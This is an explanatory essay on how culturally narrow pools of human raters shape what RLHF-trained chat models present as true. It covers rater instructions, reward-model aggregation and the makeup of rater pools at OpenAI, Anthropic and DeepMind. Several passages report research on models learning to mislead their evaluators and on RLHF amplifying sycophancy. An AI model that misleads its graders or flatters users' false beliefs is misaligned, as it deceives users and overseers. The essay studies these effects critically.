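# Whose judgments define truthfulness when AI models are trained on culturally narrow rater pools

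## How human ratings become a model's standard of truthfulness

Companies that build AI chat models train them in two broad stages. First, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. Then the company adjusts the model using the judgments of raters, people it pays or recruits to judge the model's answers. The dominant method for the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects a model's tone, its refusals and what it presents to users as true. The raters whose judgments go into one model form its rater pool. A pool is culturally narrow when its members represent few countries, languages or social groups compared with the model's users.

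Suppose a user asks a model whether sleeping with slices of raw onion in your socks cures a cold, as many people believe. The model produces three answers, and a rater ranks them. The blunt answer is that it does not work and that no good evidence supports it. The softened answer is that many families swear by it, that onions contain sulphur compounds, and that most colds clear up within ten days. The hedged answer is that the model is not certain, but the onions probably do very little.

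Truth is a property of statements, so whether onions in socks shorten a cold doesn't depend on who asks or who grades the answer. Truthfulness is a property of the speaker, and a model is truthful if it states what is true and does not state what is false. Each sentence of the softened answer passes that test, but the answer is still misleading because it tends to create a false belief. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, explicitly rules out this kind of answer. The methods of misleading people that it forbids include technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implicature (implicature is what a speaker conveys without saying it).

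A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of football linesmen, who do their best to report whether a player is offside but sometimes get it wrong, and so mislead even a capable referee. On those calls they are honest but not truthful. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, makes the same distinction. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept, and it scores accuracy separately against the facts.

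A model's honesty is hard to judge because its beliefs are hard to determine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* addresses this by treating the answers a model gives consistently as its beliefs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, saw no way to read a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. A rater looking at three texts about onions cannot see a model's beliefs either, so whatever her form calls "honesty", she can judge only whether an answer is true and whether it would mislead someone.

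She also reacts to credibility, which is how believable a statement seems to a given person, whether or not it is true. Wording alone can change it. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's incorrect turns, but only 34% when the researchers added a hedge to exactly those turns. Acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the system itself chose where to hedge, the changes in acceptance were not statistically significant. Hedges are useful if they fall on the errors, but a rater who marks an answer down because it sounds unsure is judging its credibility rather than its truth, and the training data will not show the difference.

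### From written instructions to the final model

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how raters' judgments shape a model. Their model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. The account is old for the field, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes the basic procedure in much the same terms.

The standard of truthfulness starts with the written instructions given to raters. In the final evaluations of InstructGPT, raters had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and "truthful" meant that an output contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. In one worked example, the question is why Hillary Clinton went to jail. She never did, so the model should refute the premise, and the reply "It's not totally clear" fails. The researchers also considered foreign users to some extent, telling raters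 not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the American one. In borderline cases, raters were to use their own taste and choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

The raters' instructions changed partway through the project. While producing the training data, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, unless an answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and the stakes were low. Medical advice counted as high stakes. A rater who found the softened onion answer the most helpful could therefore have ranked it first during training and last during evaluation, following her instructions both times.

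Coyne doubts that raters can tell from the words "helpful, truthful, and harmless" whether to apply company policy, their own sense of the words, or their community's standards. He thinks this vagueness may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) add in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that unclear instructions can push judgments in a consistent direction as well as make them noisier.

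The next step is to screen the raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They chose people partly by how often a candidate's judgments matched the researchers' when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. They acknowledged that this procedure aligns the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and the researchers. Coyne notes that an Anthropic team in 2022, by contrast, did not filter its raters by agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit.

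The raters who pass then compare answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs with a preferred answer and a rejected one. These pairs are called preference data, and they don't include the raters' reasons. One rater may rank the softened onion answer first because it is kind, another because she thinks onions work, and a third because she found the blunt answer rude, but their choices are recorded identically. Raters also ticked boxes, including one for made-up facts, but the next training step used the rankings instead. Any two of InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

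The company uses the preference data to train a second model, called a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how highly raters would score the answer. Truth affects this score only as far as it influenced the raters. The model also learns the raters' habits. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked at which texts human raters had chosen and rejected in existing preference datasets, and found a bias against wording that expresses doubt but no matching bias towards emphatic certainty. A reward model in the same study scored plain statements much higher than emphatic ones and also marked down doubt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) moved closer to measuring truthfulness, rather than just preference, by using questions with known answers. Every reward model it tested favoured a wrong answer stated flatly over a wrong answer stated with uncertainty,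 and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

Last, the company trains the chat model. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model's scores replaced the raters' judgments. Some developers now skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the preference data, so raters' judgments still shape it.

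InstructGPT became more truthful after this training, at least on the tests its makers used. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. It also improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but that gain is hard to judge because Ouyang and colleagues describe it as a doubling in their introduction and as "small but significant" in their results.

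*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used 35 evaluators for question answering. They were native English speakers with experience of the kind of reading the task required, and many were teachers, writers or editors. After RLHF, they approved the model's answers more often, even though the answers were not correct more often. They also accepted wrong answers more often than before.

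### Other places where people decide what is true

Ratings are the best-known route by which human judgment gets into a model, but there are several others.

- Raters write example answers before any ranking begins, and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT's set covered about 13,000 prompts. If the writers habitually open with "many people find that…", the model picks up the habit before anyone has compared anything.
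- Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. They find the faults they think to look for, and somebody who has never heard of a remedy will not test whether the model oversells it.
- The answer keys of truthfulness tests contain judgments too. Evaluators for *TruthfulQA* (2021) gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as truthful. One sample answer is that the speaker isn't sure but thinks humans use around 10% of their brains. That is a myth, and the answer scores 0.7. So a hedged falsehood passes here, while InstructGPT's raters had to fail a vague reply that left a false premise standing.
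- AI judges, language models that score answers in place of people, now do much of the marking. They can waver. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 17 answers came through a revision step without a single character changing, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still changed its truthfulness label on one of them.
- People also choose the written rules that AI judges apply and that companies train their models to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a suite of tests for how well models keep to them.
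- Ordinary users sometimes act as raters. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to pick the better of two answers, and they presume that the choice feeds a later reward model.

### What a rater can look up and what she cannot

Raters can check some of the judgments in the onion case against outside evidence. They can look for clinical trials of the remedy and find out how long colds last. They can also check the Clinton question and whether a summary adds details that were not in the original text. Two careful raters with very different backgrounds should agree on these. But they may not look for the evidence, and a rater in a hurry will fall back on what sounds right. Some instructions even invite this. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) told raters to label a sentence as reasonably true if "a typical adult would find this to be accurate", which is a definition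 of credibility and doesn't specify where the typical adult lives.

Other judgments have no source to check against, and the companies' own rules depend heavily on them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec shows this best. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026. One of the five is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

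How much emphasis each view deserves is one such judgment. OpenAI (2025) wanted its models to give each view attention in proportion to its evidence and its level of acceptance. Trials can settle the evidence for a remedy, but its level of acceptance depends on whom you count, since a fringe belief in one country may be standard practice in another.

Raters also have to decide which sources to trust. For factual questions, OpenAI asked for information from "reliable sources" and emphasis on the positions with the strongest scientific support. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Suppose a national health ministry recommends a remedy. A rater who trusts the ministry and a rater who doesn't can both say they are applying the rule.

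Researchers can partly check whether a model hedges adequately by counting, over thousands of answers, how often it is right when it claims to be 70% sure. The count doesn't show whether "probably" was the right word for a particular reader and sentence, because people also hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) collects research showing that speakers hedge to be polite, and do it more with someone of higher status, such as a manager, a teacher or a parent. One rater could therefore find the hedged onion answer evasive, while another finds it polite.

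The misleading omission may be the hardest of the four. OpenAI's 2025 rules say a model lies if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, and that depends on what the user already understands. Anthropic says a model may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. It urges more care with alternative medicine, though more to avoid harm than for the sake of honesty. Someone who grew up with the custom of putting onions in socks may hear a question about it as a question about a custom and want no disclaimer, while a person new to the practice will probably hear a medical question and find the same answer misleading.

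InstructGPT offers some evidence that who the raters are might not matter much for a model's honesty. Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second group of raters who had taken no screening test and contributed no training data, and this group preferred the model's answers at about the same rate as the original raters did. But both groups came through the same two hiring channels, and the comparison measured overall preference without separating out truthfulness. A narrow pool would affect a model's honesty only if people from different places disagreed about whether the same answer is true, misleading or believable, and if their disagreements survived the pooling of many raters' judgments, the reward model and the final round of training.

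## Why the choice of raters could matter: the argument from theory

Whether a company makes a mistake by hiring all its raters in two countries depends on what it wants them for, and companies seldom say. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to the many cases the designers have no time to decide, give evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the people the model will affect.

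### What raters are for

If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, they do the job well when they answer as the designers would. The company should therefore recruit people who agree with its staff, check their work against answers the staff have written, and dismiss those who diverge too far. It can treat disagreement among raters as noise and keep a simple yes-or-no label. Coyne puts InstructGPT, which screened raters for agreement, in this category. Under this model, a narrow pool is not a defect. Coyne would even expect the raters to resemble the designers, and he calls worries about diversity here "simply misplaced."

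Choosing raters who agree with the designers is a sensible way to decide how cheerful a model should sound, but a poor way to decide whether onions in socks cure a cold. The designers have no special knowledge of colds, and a rater who has read the trials should be able to correct them. Coyne allows for designers whose only preference is that the model gets the facts right. But then the company should recruit raters for accuracy instead of agreement, and their ratings are evidence about the facts.

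Raters who give evidence about facts need to know the subject. Agreement between them is a fair check on their work, because people who track the same fact should converge, and a majority verdict is usually good enough. Coyne places factual accuracy in this role, with a medication dose as his example. Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. For that, the company needs a representative sample, or people who are unusually good at judging what their neighbours think. Low agreement then doesn't suggest bad work, and the company should record the share of raters on each side, because it is trying to measure that share.

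Truthfulness, as companies define it for raters, involves both a medical question and a question about people in Manila. The first is whether the onion remedy works, and the second is whether the softened answer leaves people there believing that it does.

Raters with authority are something like a small legislature. Their judgments count because of who they are, and the company has to accept those judgments even when it disagrees. Coyne thinks raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has consented to their authority. Screening them for agreement with staff would defeat the purpose of giving them authority. How to pool their answers is a moral question, and majority rule is only a starting point.

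A vote cannot change whether onions work, so authority seems out of place in judgments of truth. Coyne's own example is harder. He asks whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but he still leaves the decision to representatives of the public, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. One could object that a model that declines to state a plain fact is failing its users, and that no electorate can excuse this. Either way, the public would be deciding whether the model answers, not who won the election.

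### When a majority gets the facts right

When raters give evidence about facts, a theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet supports pooling many judgments. His jury theorem applies when people choose between two answers, one of which is correct whatever they decide. Everyone must have the same chance of being right, above one half, and their judgments must be independent, so that one person being right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under those conditions, the majority of an odd-numbered group is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

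If 15 raters are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right about 79% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly 8, 9, 10 and so on up to 15 of them are right. With 101 raters, the figure rises to about 98%. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. It is right about 21% of the time with 15 raters and about 2% with 101.

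Independence is the condition that a culturally narrow pool is most likely to break. Even raters who never meet can make the same mistakes, because separate votes can have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several, including shared evidence, a shared language and shared concepts. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated". *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* applies the point to courts, where votes depend on the evidence all the jurors saw rather than directly on whether the defendant is guilty. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help. Raters who type the onion question into the same search engine and read the same first result are in much the same position.

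A small change to the example shows how shared false beliefs make a majority less accurate. Suppose that on three quarters of questions the common beliefs in a country support the right answer, and each rater there is right 70% of the time. On the other quarter they support a wrong answer, and each rater is right 30% of the time. Each rater's average accuracy is still 60%, but a majority of 15 is now right only 72.5% of the time. Adding raters can't raise that above 75%, because it makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the questions where the common beliefs are wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a theorem of this kind, in which large groups are fallible but still more accurate than small ones.

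People who grew up in different places may have different misconceptions. Including them in the same pool makes it less likely that all the raters are wrong about the same question, which is a reason to recruit widely even if accuracy is the only goal. Recruiting widely won't help with mistakes that people make everywhere.

A rater's chance of being right also changes with the question. Suppose a user in Nairobi asks whether a pharmacy there can sell a certain painkiller without a prescription. Raters who live elsewhere and don't look it up will probably go by the rules they know, so say each is right 40% of the time. The majority of 15 such raters would be right 21% of the time, while the majority of three Nairobi raters who are each right 90% of the time would be right 97% of the time. If those three locals replaced three of the 15 outsiders, the majority would be right only about half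 the time, because the 12 remaining outsiders would often outvote them. Sending questions about Nairobi only to the locals therefore improves accuracy much more than adding a few locals to a general pool.

### What a reward model does with a divided pool

Where one rater judges each pair of answers, nobody takes a vote. The pooling happens when the company fits the reward model to everyone's choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat this step as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score, r, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

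P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Turned round, the formula gives the score gap that fits a set of choices. If raters prefer A in a share p of comparisons, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Who the raters were appears nowhere in either formula.

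Let A be the blunt onion answer and B the softened one, and suppose there are two groups of raters. The numbers are invented. Group 1 prefers the blunt answer 80% of the time and group 2 prefers it 30% of the time. If 90% of the pool comes from group 1, the blunt answer wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of comparisons, and the gap is ln(75/25), or about 1.10. Other mixtures give other gaps:

| Share of the pool from group 1 | Comparisons won by the blunt answer | Reward gap in favour of the blunt answer |
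|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 35% | −0.62 |

Below 40%, the reward model scores the softened answer higher instead. The company has recruited different raters, but no rater has changed her mind and the evidence on onions is the same.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects her choices but the reward model never receives it. They imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from customer feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The example is hypothetical and concerns helpfulness, but it is close to a misleading omission, since a poorer student could conclude that no such aid exists.

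The data cannot even show what kind of disagreement produced a result. An evenly mixed pool prefers the blunt answer 55% of the time, but so would a pool of like-minded people who each find the two answers almost equally good. The reward gap would be 0.20 in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater is not enough to distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing views, but that two are enough under fairly mild assumptions.

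With three or more answers, Bradley–Terry fitting starts to favour compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given enough data and a flexible enough reward model, it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives on average. Suppose 55% of raters rank the blunt answer first, the hedged one second and the softened one last, while the other 45% rank them hedged, softened, blunt. The blunt answer beats each rival 55 to 45. But the hedged answer beats the softened one every time, so it averages 72.5% against the blunt answer's 55% and gets the highest reward. This shows that the answer most raters rank first can lose. It doesn't predict that hedged answers will win in practice, because experiments have found that real reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

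The company could instead take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting, as Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems do. The blunt answer would then rank first again. The same raters with the same opinions produce a different standard, depending on a technical choice that few of them would know about.

Reward models used in practice also score all answers with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can sometimes score one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first, a problem that recruiting a wider pool of raters would not fix.

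### How training widens a small gap

The chat model then trains against these scores, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, which real training only approximates, the odds of the model giving answer A rather than B become

new odds = original odds × exp(reward gap / penalty strength)

The evenly mixed pool prefers the blunt answer 55 to 45. If the penalty strength is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives about 7.4 blunt answers for each softened one, or the blunt answer 88% of the time. This is because the gap of 0.20 divided by 0.1 is about 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4. The pool with 90% from group 1 would produce odds of about 59,000 to 1 for the blunt answer, and the pool with 10% about 490 to 1 against it. Two companies that differed only in which of these pools they hired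 would have models that almost never gave the same answer.

These results depend heavily on the penalty. At a strength of 1, the trained model would reproduce the 55–45 split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider raters who favour one answer 51 to 49. With no penalty, the model's best strategy is always to give the majority's answer. They call this extreme case "preference collapse". Stopping training early reduces the distortion, but in their analysis it cannot remove it entirely.

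The result also depends on the original model. If that model had learned the softened answer from its training text and gave it ten times as often as the blunt one, training on the evenly mixed pool's ratings would leave the softened answer slightly ahead, at about 57%. So a model's softened answers about folk remedies don't prove that its raters preferred them.

None of this arithmetic is specific to truth. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the same mathematics to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth. They consider questions where the user has a false belief, and show that under light training the model agrees with that belief more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. They trace that gap to raters who favour agreement. Under heavier training, a few agreeing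 answers with very high scores can be enough to have this effect. The effect almost disappears where the original model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks. A biased pool should therefore do most damage on questions where the model is unsure, and I expect those to include many local ones.

Shapira and colleagues contrast training on human preferences with training in which a program checks the answer, for example by running code or verifying a proof. If the program rewards wrong answers, somebody built it badly, but a reward based on human preferences can favour wrong answers and still accurately record what the raters liked. The makeup of the rater pool matters only for training on human preferences, which covers topics such as folk remedies and tactful corrections.

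Raters can also share a distortion unrelated to culture. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift many raters' judgments at once, and that such shifts can survive into the reward model and grow during training. One tired rater's mistakes may cancel out against other raters' mistakes, but a habit shared by the whole pool won't, whether it comes from a long shift or a shared upbringing. The paper presents this only as plausible, and the same caution applies to the cultural version of the argument.

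### Expertise or representation

Someone could accept all of this and still think that representation is the wrong remedy. The argument goes like this:

1. Whether a statement is true does not depend on who judges it.
2. A truthful model states what is true and does not state what is false.
3. So a rater's judgment of truthfulness is useful only if it is correct.
4. Some people are correct more often than others, because they know more or check more carefully.
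5. A company should therefore hire the people who are most often correct, wherever they live, and has no reason to make its pool resemble its users.

The jury theorem gives this some support. A single rater who is right 80% of the time is slightly more accurate than the majority vote of 15 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that adding less competent members to a group can lower its accuracy, because their errors can outweigh the benefit of numbers.

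The first premise is correct, and the rest follows fairly well for the question of whether onions cure colds. But "wherever they live" needs more care, because where people live affects what they know. Raters in Nairobi are the experts on Nairobi's pharmacies. So even on this argument, a company with users everywhere shouldn't send every question to the same narrow pool. It needs varied expertise, which is different from proportional representation. Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of relevant differences, from a representative one, which matches the population's proportions. He thinks diversity is what matters for finding out facts such as who an answer might harm.

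The company must also work out who is most often correct. It could test candidates, but somebody has to write the answer key, and if the designers write it, any local misconceptions they hold will affect who is hired. Hiring by credentials is also imperfect, because a university degree may be a misleading sign of competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses this difficulty in politics, where some philosophers favour rule by the competent. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people excluded from power could reasonably object, since nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is competent. His argument applies only loosely to raters, because nobody has a right to work as one.

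The second premise is the weakest, because companies also want answers that don't mislead. A medical expert can confirm every sentence of the softened onion answer and still not know what a reader in Manila will conclude from it. Hiring skilled fact-checkers doesn't settle that question, or other judgments that raters cannot look up, such as how much emphasis a view deserves.

That reply is right but incomplete, because it covers two different situations. Some of these judgments have answers that are facts about the audience. Researchers could show the softened answer to people in Manila and ask them afterwards whether onions cure colds. Representation then matters as it does in an opinion poll, because a pool drawn from elsewhere is a bad sample. Other judgments, such as how much space to give a custom that half a country follows, have no independent answer. Where reasonable people keep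 disagreeing and no outside standard settles the question, Coyne thinks it is a mistake to treat raters as sources of evidence. Either the designers or representatives of the public decide.

He also points out that honesty is not a single quality, and recommends that companies split such judgments into parts and handle each separately. For the onion answer, a company might ask people who can read clinical trials whether it is accurate, and ask a sample of likely readers what they took from it. Asking only which answer is better combines the two judgments. How often this matters depends on how many judgments in a real dataset are impossible to check, and that number can't be derived from theory.

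### Disagreement as information

If raters disagree partly because they understand an answer differently, averaging their choices discards information about those differences. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued this in *Truth Is a Lie*, years before InstructGPT. Their raters read medical sentences with two highlighted terms and chose the relation each sentence expressed between the terms, such as "treats", "causes" or "prevents". The task therefore measured how people interpret sentences, not whether the sentences were true or anyone was honest.

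One sentence stated that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and every rater chose "treats". Raters split on another, which stated that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT during the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus. That sentence only implies that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would otherwise be irrelevant. Aroyo and Welty concluded that the split measured how unclear the sentence was. In their experiments, the pattern of answers settled at about 15 raters per sentence, whereas most examples in most datasets at the time had only one rater.

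They also warned against the usual remedy of writing longer instructions. Detailed guidelines made raters agree more, but by forcing them into choices they might not believe in. In one older project, the rules required raters to record Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital because a sentence said she had gone elsewhere to get away from it. High agreement among a company's raters may therefore be an effect of the company's own rules.

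Their results on expertise are more mixed than they suggest. Averaged over 12 relations, the crowd was right 81% of the time and the medical experts 79%. But the experts did better on seven of the 12, and the crowd's lead comes from a single relation, "associated with", on which the crowd scored 87% and the experts 31%. Without that relation, the experts average 84% and the crowd 80%. In one case, the experts marked a sentence as saying that haemophilia causes a certain joint disease because they knew that it does, although the sentence said only that a physician had identified a relationship between the two. A rater who knows a subject well may similarly fail to notice that an answer would mislead somebody who doesn't.

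Aroyo and Welty went further and claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closest to consensus. Their evidence doesn't support that. Readers can reasonably differ over what the DDT sentence says, but whether antibiotics cure typhus doesn't depend on how they read it. The narrower claim, that disagreement can reveal something about the sentence or its readers, is enough to suggest that averaging wastes information. That claim still has supporters. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues and criticised the "consensus trap", their term for the habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise.

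To use disagreement as information, researchers need a way to tell thoughtful dissenters from careless workers. Aroyo and Welty labelled a rater as low quality if she consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other rater. They report that their measures were more than 90% effective at finding poor workers. But a careful rater could meet both criteria if she were the only one from her country. The same test might keep her if the pool included a few more people who read the sentences as she does.

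## Who the raters and red-teamers are: company records, papers and reporting

OpenAI sent a voluntary, anonymous survey to the roughly 40 contractors in InstructGPT's rater pool, and 19 replied. The nationality percentages that Ouyang and colleagues report work out to about four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. So seven of the 18 or so people who gave a nationality were the only respondents from their country. The survey doesn't cover the nationalities of the contractors who didn't reply.

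InstructGPT's raters were a fairly international group for the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, 21 of the raters who compared summaries answered a similar survey. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes those raters as varied but more likely to be White and American. InstructGPT's raters were similar to one another in age and education. Of the 19 who replied, about three quarters were under 35 and 17 had a university degree.

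Later writers have misreported these figures. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, describes the raters as based mostly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the US (17%), but 53% is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and 17% is the share with American nationality. The ethnicity figure is itself odd, since 53% is ten people and only four were Filipino. The published table lists even the options nobody chose but doesn't include "South Asian", so the Bangladeshi and Indian raters may have picked the closest option. Ouyang and colleagues' only statement about residence is that most of their raters were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. That fits the nationalities if they counted Bangladesh as Southeast Asia, or if many of the raters lived abroad.

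OpenAI tried for some breadth when hiring raters. Besides checking how often candidates agreed with its researchers, it had them write answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven. Because the law prevented it from hiring by demographic group, it also asked which topics or cultural groups candidates felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about. That question concerned offence, and OpenAI did not ask candidates which countries' medicines, laws or news they knew well enough to check.

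To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. Colleagues therefore rarely had the chance to outvote the Zimbabwean rater, but if everyone did equal work, her rankings made up about a fortieth of the data. She also had few chances to use what she knew about Zimbabwe, because at least 96% of the prompts were in English and most of the prompts used for ranking came from customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

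### The early pools at Anthropic and DeepMind

Anthropic's first large set of preference data came mostly from Americans. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers first invited experienced US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. They kept the ones whose conversations with the model were the most sophisticated and varied, and later added contractors from Upwork.

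They also tried workers from other countries and judged the quality of their data to be "considerably lower". The researchers relied on spot-checks and acknowledge that they made no systematic study. They checked how well people wrote because they expected good writers to also be good judges of a model's answers. A Vietnamese nurse who writes clumsy English might know more about cold remedies than a fluent American, and a writing test would probably not reveal that.

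The researchers asked workers to choose the more helpful and honest of two answers. They told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The data therefore mostly record which answer people liked. The workers' choices matched the researchers' own only about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor.

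DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came closer to measuring truthfulness with Sparrow, a model that could search the web and show its evidence. DeepMind also used the narrowest rater pool of the early projects. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) accepted only native English speakers who lived in the United Kingdom and had at least an undergraduate degree for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Of these raters, 81% were White, 4% South Asian and 2% South East Asian.

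Sparrow's raters marked whether an answer was plausible and whether the search results supported it. Glaese and colleagues called this goal "correct" rather than "honest", since their methods did not address honesty directly. They found that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

Besides choosing between answers, the raters tried to make Sparrow break 23 written rules. One rule allowed only statements that "could plausibly be true", which partly tests credibility. Another forbade endorsing "views commonly considered to be conspiracy theories", and the researchers based it on Wikipedia's page about conspiracy theories. What is "commonly" considered a conspiracy theory depends on the group of people, and for this model British graduates decided. These two rules received 932 and 734 ratings, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming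 to have feelings or opinions.

Even in this fairly uniform group, two raters picking the best of three answers agreed only 67% of the time, excluding ties. So a good deal of disagreement between raters has nothing to do with which country they live in, and a company can't conclude from disagreement among its raters that its pool is diverse.

### What has come out since

Companies have published much less about their later rater pools. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about the people who rated answers for GPT-4 or OpenAI's follow-up work.

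*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture and values this kind of training reflects, gives a more optimistic account. It argues that the people giving OpenAI feedback have become much more diverse, because ChatGPT's users in 193 countries can now rate its answers. But users may not give feedback in all of those countries, and the figure doesn't show how much weight OpenAI puts on the feedback. One advantage of user feedback over a hired pool is that people in Nairobi can rate answers about Nairobi. Users are less useful as judges of truth, because someone who asks whether a pharmacy can sell her a painkiller usually doesn't know the answer.

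Most of what is known about current pools comes from leaks and reporting. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses internal documents to describe a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, a contractor summarises what they think the user wants, then rates and criticises several possible replies. One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

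A Project Lily contractor therefore weighs accuracy as one of several qualities. The softened onion answer is warm, and she has to decide whether it is warm enough to make up for leaving out that the remedy doesn't work. If OpenAI uses her written criticism in training, it improves on InstructGPT's rankings because it records why she preferred an answer.

The summary of what the user wants may matter even more. Before rating anything, the contractor has to decide whether a question about onions in socks is about medicine or a custom, and her own background may sway her. Cox found that some prompts come with a summary of the user's past conversations, which can help by including where the user may live. But OpenAI first runs conversations through a filter meant to remove personal information, so she can't count on knowing where the user lives.

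Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that about 1,400 US-based raters worked on Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. One of them, Ricardo Levario, graded and rewrote AI answers. He had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade before a recruiter looking for teachers contacted him. Most of GlobalLogic's better-paid workers, whom it calls "super raters", have a master's degree or a doctorate.

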